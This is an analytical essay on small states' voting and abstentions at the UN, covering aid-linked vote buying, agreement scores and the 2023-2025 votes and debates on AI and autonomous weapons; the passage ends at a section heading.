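
They model each vote as a game with two moves. The aid recipient votes with or against the United States, and the United States then decides whether to reward a vote with it or punish a vote against it. If r is the chance of a reward and p the chance of a punishment, the recipient votes with the United States when

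r × U(reward) + (1 − r) × U(no reward) > p × U(punishment) + (1 − p) × U(no punishment)

Here U is the value of each outcome to the recipient's government, including its view of the resolution. A government that dislikes the American position may support it if it expects opposition to lead to a cut in aid, and may oppose it if it doubts the threat. A vote alone is therefore poor evidence of what a government wants.

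To identify rewards and punishments, Carter and Stone forecast each country's aid and counted only payments outside the 95 percent confidence interval of the forecast. By this test, 4.6 percent of votes against the United States led to a punishment and 7 percent of votes with it led to a reward. Even if aid were unrelated to voting, about 2.5 percent of payments should fall above the interval and about 2.5 percent below it, so some of these cases are probably noise.

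Democracies voted with the United States on 41 percent of important votes, and other countries did so on 29 percent. Carter and Stone conclude that this difference has little to do with shared values. In their estimates, poor democracies disagree with the United States more than autocracies do, but they face more believable threats and promises. This is because Congress likes to give aid to democracies, and the United States is reluctant to cut off the autocracies it relies on.

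Chiou, Hug and Høyland (2020) reran this analysis in a preliminary paper, *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly*, and dispute key parts of it. The original model assumes that nothing unmeasured links a country's vote to the American decision that follows. They find this implausible because the same governments deal with each other year after year and aid can come before a vote as an inducement. Once they allowed for such links, democracies no longer looked clearly more exposed to punishment. In their larger dataset, the United States also fairly often increased aid to countries after they voted against it. They cite Woo and Chung (2018), who found that, since the Cold War, countries moving away from the United States have tended to receive more aid.

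A link between aid and Assembly votes is thus likely, but researchers disagree about its direction. The estimates are also old. Dreher and colleagues describe a 1983 law that restricted aid to consistent opponents of the United States until Congress removed the restriction in 1990. The name of the *United Nations Voting Accountability Act of 2025*, a bill introduced in the Senate in June 2025, suggests that the idea still has supporters. But the United States closed its main aid agency that summer and now also uses tariffs as a threat. No one has published a comparable estimate of what a vote costs a small state under these conditions.

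### Missions without staff or instructions

Some abstentions and absences have nothing to do with pressure. Heraty and Kilby point out in *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN* that a delegate may have no instructions from home. They also summarise a 2014 study by Diana Panke, which found that states with small economies and understaffed missions often skip votes out of necessity and save their effort for the subjects that matter most at home.

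The pace of voting makes this worse. On 24 December 2024 the Assembly took 66 decisions in two and a quarter hours, 38 of them by recorded vote. The United States voted yes on two paragraphs of a text about the effects of nuclear war and afterwards told the secretariat that it had meant to vote no. Delegations amended 18 votes on a budget resolution in the same session, mostly from yes to abstention. If a mission as large as the American one makes such mistakes, a mission with four or five diplomats will make them too. The US State Department's yearly report uses the original votes, so a small state's mistake stays in the report even after the state corrects it.

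Brazys and Panke, in *Why do state change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?*, found that poor states, which are often small, change their votes more than others do. Many abstain or stay away at first, then take a position once they decide that the subject matters to them. States that depend on aid also tend to vote inconsistently. A small state's first abstention on a subject as new as AI is therefore weak evidence of a settled policy.

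States can also miss votes deliberately. Coggins and Morse (2022), in *Your Silence Speaks Volumes*, argue that absence can be a form of protest or a way of managing competing interests. In later work, which Heraty and Kilby summarise, they looked for states that missed one vote but cast others on the same day. Such absences were more likely when the United States voted yes and Russia voted no, and less likely when those votes were reversed. Votes that divided the United States and China showed a similar pattern. An absent state lets each side suppose that it would have voted their way, whereas an abstention puts its neutrality on record. But when Israel, then a country of about eight million people, missed the Assembly's vote on Crimea in 2014 and blamed a strike at its foreign ministry, American officials angrily rejected the excuse.

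### How governments have answered votes

The best-known punishment for a Council vote followed a no vote. In November 1990 the Council authorised force against Iraq, which had occupied Kuwait. Yemen, an elected member but not a small state, voted against, and Kuziemko and Werker note that the United States cut aid to Yemen. China abstained. According to a congressman quoted by Dreher and colleagues, the US government unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to China immediately after the vote.

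In December 2017 President Donald Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that voted against the United States over its recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The General Assembly still adopted a resolution against the recognition by 128 votes to 9, with 35 abstentions. Four Pacific island states, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Nauru and Palau, were among the nine that voted no. The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, then invited the 64 states that had voted no, abstained or stayed away to a reception, treating abstainers and absentees as friendly. A few months later, in the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *WTF Did the U.S. Just Say!* (2018), Haley complained that other countries had voted with the United States only 31 percent of the time in 2017 and recalled her earlier promise to be "taking names".

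An abstention can please or offend other states depending on how they expected the country to vote. In March 2011 Russia, China and Germany all abstained on a Council resolution that authorised military action in Libya. Western officials welcomed the Russian and Chinese abstentions because either country could have vetoed the resolution, but Germany's allies saw its abstention as a betrayal, according to World Politics Review's *When It Comes to U.N. Diplomacy, Not All Abstentions Are Equal* (2022). A small state in a military alliance is in Germany's position because its allies expect it to vote yes.

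On 2 March 2022 the Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Lithuania, itself a small state, cancelled a donation of Covid-19 vaccines to Bangladesh after Bangladesh abstained, the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT reported. Russia also warned against neutrality before the Assembly voted in April 2022 on suspending it from the Human Rights Council. In a note reported by Reuters, it said it would treat even an abstention or an absence as an unfriendly gesture.

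In February 2026 the United States itself abstained, along with Armenia, Hungary and Serbia, on a Ukrainian resolution that passed by 107 votes to 12 with 51 abstentions, according to Vedomosti's *США воздержались на голосовании в ООН по антироссийской резолюции* (2026). The texts of 2022 and 2026 differ, so the fall in yes votes is not an exact measure of changed opinion. But a state that abstained in 2026 was voting the same way as the United States, which was not the case in 2022.

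The Iran war of 2026 put the Council's elected members between the same powers. Russia proposed a draft on the military escalation in the Middle East. Russia, China, Pakistan and Somalia voted yes, the United States and Latvia voted no, and the other nine members abstained. With only four yes votes, the draft would have failed even without the American no vote, although Dawn called the result an American veto. Latvia was one of five small states among the elected members. The other four, Bahrain, Denmark, Liberia and Panama, abstained, as did Britain and France.

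On 7 April 2026 Bahrain submitted a draft on behalf of the Gulf states and Jordan that encouraged countries to coordinate the defence of shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, including by escorting merchant vessels. It received 11 votes in favour, including those of all five small states, but China and Russia vetoed it. Pakistan and Colombia abstained. Xinhua's *UN Security Council fails to adopt draft resolution on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador thanked them for abstaining and also thanked China and Russia. The abstentions did not affect the outcome, but Iran presented them as recognition that the text was dangerous, which shows that a state that abstains cannot control who claims its support.

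American pressure had a visible effect in the Assembly in October 2026. After a campaign by Washington, the yearly resolution against the US embargo on Cuba passed by 130 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions, while more than 160 states had supported it in 2025, according to AP's *UN condemns US economic embargo of Cuba though more nations sit out*. The small states that voted no included Costa Rica, Slovenia and Trinidad and Tobago, while Guyana, Jamaica, Palau and Solomon Islands abstained. No votes rose by 10, from 7 to 17, and abstentions by 13, from 12 to 25, which together make up the 23 countries in Bloomberg's *US Wins Over 23 More Countries in UN Vote Against Cuba Embargo*. Pressure probably does not explain all of the change, since several Latin American countries had recently elected conservative governments friendly to Trump.

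In 2026 Vanuatu, a Pacific state of roughly 300,000 people, brought a climate resolution to the Assembly. The United States asked other states to press Vanuatu to withdraw the text, but Vanuatu did not, and the Assembly adopted it. To stop the resolution, the United States would have had to persuade Vanuatu to withdraw it or find a majority against it, whereas on Cuba it needed only to sway individual governments to improve the tally.

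### What an abstention is worth in a score

Researchers often reduce such records to a number. A simple agreement score gives a yes vote 1, an abstention 0.5 and a no vote 0. Agreement between two states is one minus the average gap between their votes:

agreement = 1 − (sum of the gaps between the two states' votes) / (number of votes)

Two states score 1 if they always vote alike and 0 if one votes yes and the other no every time. The Council's votes on its two Iran war drafts are far too few for a serious score, but they can illustrate the arithmetic.

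| Elected members | Russian draft | Hormuz draft | Agreement with the US | Agreement with Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | No | Yes | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Bahrain, Denmark, DR Congo, Greece, Liberia, Panama | Abstain | Yes | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Colombia | Abstain | Abstain | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Somalia | Yes | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pakistan | Yes | Abstain | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Colombia supported neither draft and Somalia supported both, yet they get identical scores, so the score can't be used to tell whether a state stayed out of a dispute or supported both sides.

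The main alternative is the ideal-point method of Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), which Dreher and colleagues used as one of their measures of closeness to the United States. It places each state at a point θ on a single line, choosing the positions that best explain all the votes. Each resolution has two cut-points and a weight β, which measures how sharply the resolution divides states along the line. For each state, the model computes z = βθ + random error. The state votes yes if z is below the lower cut-point, abstains if z is between the two, and votes no if z is above the upper one. Resolutions that return unchanged from year to year keep the same cut-points, so the model can separate a change in a state's position from a change in the agenda.

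The agreement score and the ideal-point model both place an abstention between yes and no. In the agreement score it is always exactly halfway, while in the ideal-point model its meaning depends on which other states abstained. If nearly everyone votes yes and only states at one end of the model's scale abstain, an abstention is strong evidence that a state belongs at that end, but it hardly changes the estimate if the abstainers are scattered along the scale. Neither method can be used to identify abstentions that occurred because a delegation received no instructions from its capital.

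Carter and Stone counted abstentions as agreement with the United States because American diplomats often work hard to obtain them. They found similar results when they counted abstentions as disagreement.

The U.S. State Department has changed how it treats abstentions when it scores how often countries vote with the United States. Its *Voting Practices in the United Nations* for 2005 divided identical votes by the total of identical and opposite votes, leaving out abstentions and absences. A state that agreed with the United States five times and abstained on everything else would have scored 100 percent. The department began to count abstentions with its report for 2017, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. Its *Report to Congress on Voting Practices in the United Nations for 2024* gives a country one point for voting as the United States did, and half a point if only one of the two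 abstained or if the country did not vote. This is the same as the simple agreement score except in how it treats absences.

The department says that persuading a country to abstain can be a step towards changing its vote, or a useful result in itself. It says that persuading a country to stay away also takes effort, and that staying away lets the country avoid a break with its regional group. In 2024 other countries scored 46 percent on average. A state that abstained on every vote would have scored at least 50 percent, so a small state that disagrees with Washington can improve its score by abstaining.

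All these scores leave out resolutions adopted without a recorded vote, which made up about 72 percent of the Assembly's resolutions in 2024. Hug observed in *What's in a vote* (2012) that few if any studies take them into account. A state may agree with the United States on most resolutions and still get a low score, because only the contested ones count.

### Four readings of an abstention, and how to test them

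A state that abstains may be politely opposing a text, hedging between two powers, following a principle or waiting for instructions, and the published result does not show which.

If a state abstains because it opposes a resolution, its objections should also appear elsewhere. It may have tried to amend the text, voted against single paragraphs or opposed similar resolutions in the past. A change in how it votes is also informative. When a state that had for years supported the resolution against the American embargo on Cuba abstained after an American campaign, its view of the embargo may not have changed, but its vote became less useful to Cuba.

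A hedging state would be expected to abstain when its partners disagree and vote freely when they do not. This pattern should hold across unrelated subjects and for texts from both sides, and the state should give vague reasons for abstaining or none. Colombia's two abstentions on the Iran war fit this pattern, but they also fit a rule of never supporting a text that blames only one side. A draft that criticised both sides would help to distinguish these explanations, since a state following that rule could support it, while a hedging state would still worry about offending a partner.

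A principled abstention should come with a reason that stays the same when the sponsor changes. Ideally, the state also names a condition for voting yes, and votes yes when sponsors meet it. Singapore's abstention on the nuclear ban in 2017 meets the first criterion, because its explanations have hardly changed since. The second has not been tested, because the treaty's text is the same and the nuclear powers are still outside it. A hedging state can easily write a principled explanation of vote, so consistency over several years is better evidence than the wording of any single statement.

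If a mission had no instructions, the signs should be different. The state gives no explanation, misses other votes on the same day, or corrects its vote afterwards. It may also vote yes when the same text reaches the plenary a few weeks later. Instructions are most likely to be missing in small missions and on technical subjects. However, an ambassador who expects trouble can also avoid asking for instructions, and outsiders could not tell the difference.

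Governments may also abstain because they are divided. Weyrauch, in *Signalling opposition or struggling to compromise?*, proposes that a key reason for abstaining is that coalition parties cannot agree on how to vote. The Netherlands abstained for a similar reason in 2016, when its parliament asked it to vote for nuclear ban talks and the United States asked it to vote against them. The best evidence of such conflicts is domestic, such as parliamentary motions and public disputes between ministers. Small democracies often reveal more through these sources than through their diplomats in New York.

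### Declared neutrality

A state that declares itself neutral promises to stay out of wars between other states. It may not send troops or weapons to either side, but the law of neutrality does not govern how it votes at the UN. The Swiss government held for years that a seat on the Security Council was compatible with neutrality, and Switzerland served its first term in 2023 and 2024.

According to the U.S. State Department, the Council held 54 votes in 2024 and adopted 30 resolutions unanimously, so Switzerland voted yes on more than half of the texts. It also took positions on wars, and in December 2023 it voted for a Gaza ceasefire resolution that the United States vetoed.

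Switzerland's best-known abstention came on 18 April 2024, on a draft that recommended Palestine for full UN membership. The vote was 12-1-2, with the United States vetoing the draft and Switzerland and the United Kingdom abstaining. The Swiss delegation said that admission would make more sense later, as part of an emerging peace. Neutrality did not require Switzerland to abstain. Malta, whose constitution also declares it neutral, was on the Council at the time and voted yes.

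Neutral states do not vote alike in the Assembly either. Switzerland voted to condemn the invasion of Ukraine in March 2022. In December 2025 it voted for a resolution on human trafficking on which 38 states abstained, according to the Swiss foreign ministry's list of votes, *abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 80 UNO GV*. Turkmenistan, whose permanent neutrality the Assembly recognised in 1995, was among the fifteen states that agreed least with the United States in 2024. Because the agreement score gives half a point for each abstention or absence, Turkmenistan must have often voted against the American position.

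Neutrality law applies to wars between states, so it would leave Switzerland free to vote for or against a limit on frontier AI. If a neutral government cited its neutrality to explain an abstention, the abstention would still be a political choice.

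## 2023 and 2024: the first votes on AI

The Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, with the United Kingdom presiding, and met on it again on 19 December 2024, with US Secretary of State Antony Blinken presiding. No one proposed a draft resolution at either meeting, so the Council did not vote. In the same period, the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI without a vote and held recorded votes on two resolutions about autonomous weapons and one about military AI. Small states backed nearly all of these texts. Elected members' speeches in the Council help show how far that support went.

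### What the elected members asked for

Four of the UN Security Council's ten elected members in July 2023 were small states: Albania, Gabon, Malta and Switzerland. A fifth, the United Arab Emirates, had about ten million people. None of the five asked for a binding treaty on AI in general. Ecuador, a country of some 18 million, made the clearest call for one. Its ambassador called ethical principles "indispensable but not sufficient" and asked for a legally binding international framework, according to the verbatim record of the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). Mozambique, a larger country, said that if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, governments should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor its use.

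Of the small states, Gabon took the position closest to Ecuador's. It wanted the UN to develop a regulatory framework with control mechanisms, but did not say whether the framework should be binding. Malta offered to work on a global agreement on common standards for responsible use. Albania asked for safeguards and for standards of responsible state behaviour. Switzerland wanted a framework shared by governments, companies and researchers, and stressed that existing international law applied to AI. The United Arab Emirates wanted agreed rules "before it is too late" but warned that rigid rules would hold back emerging economies.

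The small states were firmer on weapons. Malta said that states should ban lethal autonomous weapons and regulate only those systems that fully respect humanitarian and human rights law. Switzerland supported developing prohibitions and restrictions. So a government could favour binding law for one military use of AI while asking for a much looser approach to AI as a whole.

The members also disagreed about where to discuss AI. Brazil said the General Assembly was the best place for a long-term discussion and warned against treating AI mainly as a security matter. Ghana thought the wider UN membership, which had an equal stake, should work on principles. It also proposed that states voluntarily share information about their military AI. Russia preferred other forums too. It called the link between AI and threats to peace "somewhat artificial" and rejected any supranational body to oversee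 the technology. Malta, by contrast, said the Council "must push for strong AI governance". The choice of forum matters to small states outside the Council because they can vote in the Assembly but not in the Council.

No permanent member proposed binding rules for AI in general. The United States described voluntary guidelines at home and invited other governments to endorse its political declaration on military AI. China spoke of guiding principles but also said that humans must be able to press a "pause button" at critical moments. Secretary-General António Guterres went further, welcoming the idea of a UN body for AI inspired by bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also wanted states to finish negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one of two outside experts who briefed the meeting, suggested that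 the Council set up its own working group on AI, but no elected member took up the suggestion in the debate.

By December 2024 half of the Council's elected members were small states: Guyana, Malta, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Switzerland. The calls for binding law again came from larger countries and now focused on military uses. In the record of the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), Algeria said the time had come for a binding framework against military AI that violates international law. It cited the draft UN convention on cybercrime, which an Algerian-chaired committee had just completed, as proof that such agreements were possible. Mozambique recommended legally binding standards for AI in armed conflict, and Ecuador asked for a binding framework on autonomous weapons.

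Ecuador's foreign minister said that geopolitical conflict should not prevent the eventual adoption of an international regulatory body for "the physical products that make up artificial intelligence". She did not specify the products, but she most likely meant chips and computers. This was probably the closest any elected member came in these two meetings to proposing a limit on frontier AI, because developers need very large numbers of chips to train the most capable models.

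The small states mostly asked for attention and money. Guyana described weapons that can select targets without further human approval and called for "appropriate global regulations". It also looked forward to a global AI fund, which a UN advisory body had recommended, because small developing states risked missing the technology's benefits. Sierra Leone supported the same fund and wanted clear international standards for military AI, with human oversight put first. Slovenia cited reports that AI had helped to select targets in Gaza and asked the Council to consider such risks in its regular work on particular conflicts. Malta had asked for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2023, but now hoped the expert group in Geneva would reach a consensus that led to "adequate regulation". Malta may have changed its emphasis more than its policy, since it had co-sponsored that autumn's resolution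 on these weapons.

Switzerland told the meeting that effective rules were essential and that the countries leading in AI had a special responsibility. Under the Swiss presidency in October 2024, the Council had issued a statement promising to take scientific advances into account more systematically.

In December 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said the Council should help set, update "and eventually enforce" international norms on AI. Russia answered that the Council was the wrong place to discuss AI and that it was premature to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use it. An elected member seeking a binding Council decision on AI would have needed to avoid a veto from either country.

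### Two resolutions without a vote

The Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, resolution 78/265, on 21 March 2024. The United States had drafted it and negotiated with other delegations over several months. It promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, with respect for human rights, and applies only to non-military systems. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution, 78/311, on international cooperation to build AI capacity. It deals mainly with the gap between rich and poor countries in skills, infrastructure and access to AI, and also excludes military uses. Russia told the Council that it had helped draft resolution 78/311 as part of a group formed on China's initiative.

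Neither the United States nor China blocked the other's resolution. In the Council, Blinken praised the Chinese text and said it underscored a goal the United States shared, and Britain's delegate listed both texts as progress. This made it easy for small states to support both. Neither text created a legal duty or named an offending country, and the two did not conflict, since the American one was mostly about the qualities AI systems should have and the Chinese one about who should be able to use them. A government that co-sponsored both could present itself to Washington and Beijing as a partner, and doing so took only a diplomat's time.

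Ecuador told the Council in December that it had co-sponsored the Assembly's resolutions on AI. Guyana and Sierra Leone each mentioned both resolutions in the same sentence and credited both sponsors. China later promoted a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, and the United States and Morocco set up a group at the UN, open to all members, for sharing experience in adopting AI. A country with few engineers of its own could gain from both groups, so it had good reason to stay welcome in them.

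If the United States and China wanted different binding limits on AI, or if only one of them wanted a limit, a small state could no longer please both by signing two texts.

Even in 2024 the agreement was limited. Russia had let the American resolution pass, but in December its ambassador quoted the resolution's language about a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" and accused the drafters of ignoring it. A week earlier the US government had blacklisted four more Russian technology companies, including NtechLab, which makes facial recognition software.

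### The Global Digital Compact and Congo's motion

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York. It is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad statement on reforming international cooperation. In *Secretary-General Tells Security Council That ‘AI’ Must Never Equal ‘Advancing Inequality’*, Guterres called the compact the first universally endorsed framework on AI governance. In it, states committed to creating an independent scientific panel on AI and starting a global dialogue on AI governance within the UN. They also asked for options to finance AI capacity in the countries that need it most.

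The pact nearly came to a substantive vote when Russia proposed, at the last moment, an amendment to add that the UN should not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. This was consistent with what Russia had told the Council the year before, when it rejected supranational oversight of AI. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, then moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted the pact and its annexes without a vote.

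Congo, a small state of about six million people, made the motion that protected the text. The procedure also suited other small states, because the amendment repeated a UN Charter principle that many of them value, and a direct no vote would have looked like a vote against their own sovereignty. A no-action motion decides only whether the Assembly will consider a proposal, so delegations could defend a text they had spent months negotiating without taking a position on the principle. The 143 yes votes are therefore poor evidence of what those states think about international control of AI.

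### Autonomous weapons: the first two resolutions

The first recorded votes on AI were about weapons. Austria, a small state, introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 with 42 co-sponsors. The Assembly acknowledged "serious challenges and concerns", asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and others in a report, and put the subject on its agenda for the following year.

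| Text | First Committee | Plenary | Non-voting in plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164-5-8 | 152-4-11 | 26 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 161-3-13 | 166-3-15 | 9 |
| Military AI, 2024 | 165-2-6 | 159-2-5 | 27 |

In the plenary vote of 22 December 2023, Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted no, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). Belarus was the only small state among the four. China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The smallest of these, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, each had close to ten million people.

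The text on autonomous weapons lost twelve yes votes between the committee and the plenary. Low attendance at the plenary sitting, held on the last Friday before Christmas, probably explains most of the loss, rather than second thoughts about autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023* (2023) shows that the number of states not voting on the text rose from 16 to 26. Four other disarmament texts that year, on subjects as different as cyber security and help for victims of nuclear tests, also lost between eight and twelve yes votes at the same stage, while most of the rest gained a few.

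Austria proposed a new, somewhat bolder resolution in 2024. The UN General Assembly catalogue lists 16 original sponsors, including Costa Rica, Kiribati, Liechtenstein, Malta, Sierra Leone and Trinidad and Tobago. *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (Stop Killer Robots, 2024) lists 27 final sponsors, 16 of them small UN members. The resolution provided for two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to all states, the Red Cross, campaigners and industry. This mattered to the small states outside the CCW, the treaty forum in Geneva, because they could take part as full members in New York.

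The resolution noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls for treaty negotiations but did not open them. Human Rights Watch (2024) attributes this to vigorous opposition from a few states, notably the United States, and Stop Killer Robots blames a small number of highly militarised states for narrowing the text. Both organisations campaign for a treaty, so they have an interest in that account, but it is consistent with the United States voting yes once the text contained no mandate to negotiate. The sponsors gave up the mandate, which mattered most to many of them, and kept the support of a great power.

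On 2 December 2024 the plenary adopted the resolution by 166 votes to 3. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no. Fifteen countries abstained: six in eastern Europe (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine), along with China, India, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, Fiji and Nicaragua. According to the official UN General Assembly list, only ten of the UN's roughly one hundred small states did not vote yes. Belarus voted no; the three Baltic states, Fiji and Nicaragua abstained; and Dominica, Nauru, São Tomé and Príncipe and Turkmenistan have no recorded vote. Israel, with roughly ten million people, would be an eleventh if counted as small.

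Most of the objections on record concern the forum. India and Russia could each block a treaty in Geneva but not in the Assembly. India moved from a no vote to an abstention. In *India's Explanation of Vote* (2024), the Permanent Mission of India to the UN argued that the expert group in Geneva was already dealing with the full range of concerns. Russia voted against ten separate paragraphs and the text as a whole. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), its delegation said the text pursued an "unacceptable goal".

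The paragraph votes show some hesitation among supporters. One of the most disputed paragraphs got 134 yes votes and 21 abstentions in the plenary, compared with 166 and 15 for the whole resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024). However, most of that gap comes from about 25 states that voted on the whole resolution but took no part in the separate votes on its paragraphs. With twenty roll calls on one text, a small mission may simply wait for the last one.

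### The Baltic states and Fiji

Eight states that had either voted for the text or not voted in 2023 abstained in 2024. Six of them (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine) lie on or near the front line between Russia and NATO. The other two were Fiji and Nicaragua.

None of the three Baltic states is on Reaching Critical Will's list of those that explained their vote, although the United States spoke for a group of states that the list does not name. American pressure probably did not lead them to abstain, because the United States voted yes, as did Britain, France and Germany. Missing instructions are also an unlikely reason, since six governments in the same region made the same choice. These governments may have feared that new talks in New York would lead to limits on weapons they might need against a larger army. Ukraine was already fighting a larger army, and Human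 Rights Watch notes that many of the abstaining states were investing heavily in military AI.

In 2025 all three Baltic states and Poland announced that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia, which fits this reading. But Finland did the same, and it had voted yes on autonomous weapons. Norway, which also borders Russia, co-sponsored the resolution. Fear of Russia cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not account for why Estonia and Finland voted differently.

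Fiji's abstention in 2024 is harder to explain. Every other Pacific island state that voted was in favor, and Kiribati was among the original sponsors. Fiji gave no reason for its abstention, and it had given none when it abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. Both abstentions could reflect a principled objection to regulating weapons by Assembly vote, or a cautious delegation without instructions. Without a government statement or a longer run of similar votes, there is little reason to favor either explanation.

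### Five votes that arrived late

The number of yes votes rose from 161 in the committee vote on 5 November 2024 to 166 in the plenary vote on 2 December. The post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* lists the five additions, all small states: Botswana, the Central African Republic, the Republic of the Congo, Eswatini and Grenada.

They had probably missed the committee vote rather than changed their minds. The number of non-voting states fell from 16 to 9 between the two votes, while abstentions rose slightly. The clearest example is Grenada, whose delegate had spoken in the First Committee for the whole Caribbean Community in October, according to a United Nations summary. The year before, 15 Caribbean states had endorsed a declaration on the human impact of autonomous weapons. Congo had spoken for the African states at the Summit of the Future only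 six weeks before the committee vote. Even governments that speak for a whole region can miss a vote on a subject that concerns them. It would have been a mistake to count Grenada as undecided in November, and the nine states with no recorded vote in December should not be assumed to be undecided either.

### The first resolution on military AI

In 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea introduced a separate resolution on military AI, a much broader category than autonomous weapons that also includes intelligence analysis and planning. It affirms that international law applies to military AI and asks the Secretary-General to gather governments' views. The two countries had already organised international summits on responsible military AI, and the resolution brought that work to the UN.

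The First Committee adopted it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted no. The United States voted yes but reversed its position a year later. At the request of Iran, Israel and Russia, the committee also held thirteen separate votes on individual paragraphs. No paragraph received more than two no votes. Only Algeria, Argentina, Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Mexico and Russia explained their votes, so hardly any small state put its reasons on record.

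The plenary vote, on 24 December, was 159-2-5. There were six fewer yes votes than in committee, and the number of non-voting states rose from 20 to 27. At the same hurried sitting, the American delegation made two voting mistakes, and a text on the effects of nuclear war received eight fewer yes votes than it had in committee. As in 2023, the decline reflects the timing of the vote more than states' views on AI.

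This was an easy vote for small states. The United States and its main European allies were in favour, no one was drafting a treaty, and governments without military AI had nothing to change. The few countries that opposed the text could not get many others to follow them.

### What consensus hid

None of these texts created a legal duty to limit AI. The five resolutions were recommendations. The Global Digital Compact's commitments are political, and those on AI governance concerned a panel and a dialogue rather than limits on any system.

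The absence of a vote also hid how much the supporters disagreed. Ecuador wanted binding law, the United States then relied on voluntary commitments from companies, and Russia rejected international oversight of AI altogether, yet all three supported the same resolutions. A small state that co-sponsored both texts could have held any of these positions. Consensus was possible because states did not have to decide whether international limits on AI should be binding.

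The recorded votes on autonomous weapons have the same problem to a lesser degree. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument, and Human Rights Watch counted more than 100 countries worldwide that thought a treaty necessary. The United States, which had opposed any mandate to negotiate one, also voted yes in 2024. The 166 yes votes that year therefore overstate support for binding rules, perhaps by several dozen states.

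Statements by regional and political groups also do not always match their members' votes. In October 2024 Indonesia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement of developing countries, welcomed efforts towards new legally binding provisions on autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations summary. A few weeks later several of the movement's members, including India, Iran, Nicaragua and Fiji, abstained on a resolution that stopped well short of such provisions, and Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

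In December 2024, the only binding agreement on AI that speakers could cite came from outside the UN. Blinken told the Security Council that earlier that year the European Union, the United States and nine other countries had signed the first international treaty on AI, a Council of Europe convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Andorra, Iceland and San Marino were among the first to sign. The convention does not cover national defence.

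## 2025: the United States turns against AI resolutions

In December 2024 the US Secretary of State told the Security Council that the Council should help set and eventually enforce norms on AI. Nine months later a new US administration told the Council that it rejected international control of AI, and in December 2025 the United States voted against three General Assembly resolutions on military uses of AI. Small states had supported the earlier AI texts, but so had the United States. The 2025 votes are the first evidence of how small states vote on AI when the United States is opposed.

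### The Council debate of September 2025

South Korea, an elected member and then president of the Security Council, organised an open debate on AI on 24 September 2025. South Korea later said that about 80 states and observers took part (United Nations, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). The Council did not vote. Five of its ten elected members were small states: Denmark, Guyana, Panama, Sierra Leone and Slovenia.

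Panama came closest to asking for limits on AI itself. According to the United Nations' summary of the debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, Panama's foreign minister urgently called for an international regulatory framework for both the development and deployment of AI. Panama wanted transparency, equal access and effective regulation, which a government could seek through binding or voluntary rules. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global framework to contain the effects of "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power", and recalled how Africans had suffered from earlier inventions such as gunpowder.

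Guyana was more worried about falling behind, and its foreign minister, like Russia's delegate, warned that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. The president of Somalia, an elected member too large to count as a small state, spoke of a "risk of digital colonialism, particularly in Africa". Slovenia's president focused on war, saying that Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine had become testing grounds for new military technology. Denmark wanted the Council to counter misuse of AI. Among small states outside the Council, Kyrgyzstan called for international standards and regulations on responsible use, while Fiji said that AI could not resolve questions of peace and security on its own.

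Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, argued for limits on frontier AI before the Council as an outside expert. He said that some systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years and that scientists did not know how to make them safe. He backed the international "red lines" on AI that more than 200 people, including former heads of state, had just called for. According to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he also said that governments that distrust each other would need technical means to verify any agreement. The UN summary of the debate mentions no elected member who took up red lines or verification.

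The American delegate answered the calls for regulation by saying, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", and described a fixation on "so-called 'existential risks'" as a danger to progress. Given that position, the United States would have vetoed a binding Council decision on AI. According to the Stimson Center, four Council members made no claim about governance in the joint statement on AI they issued at the end of the year. The new American policy faced a vote only in the Assembly, where no state has a veto.

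### Three votes in one morning

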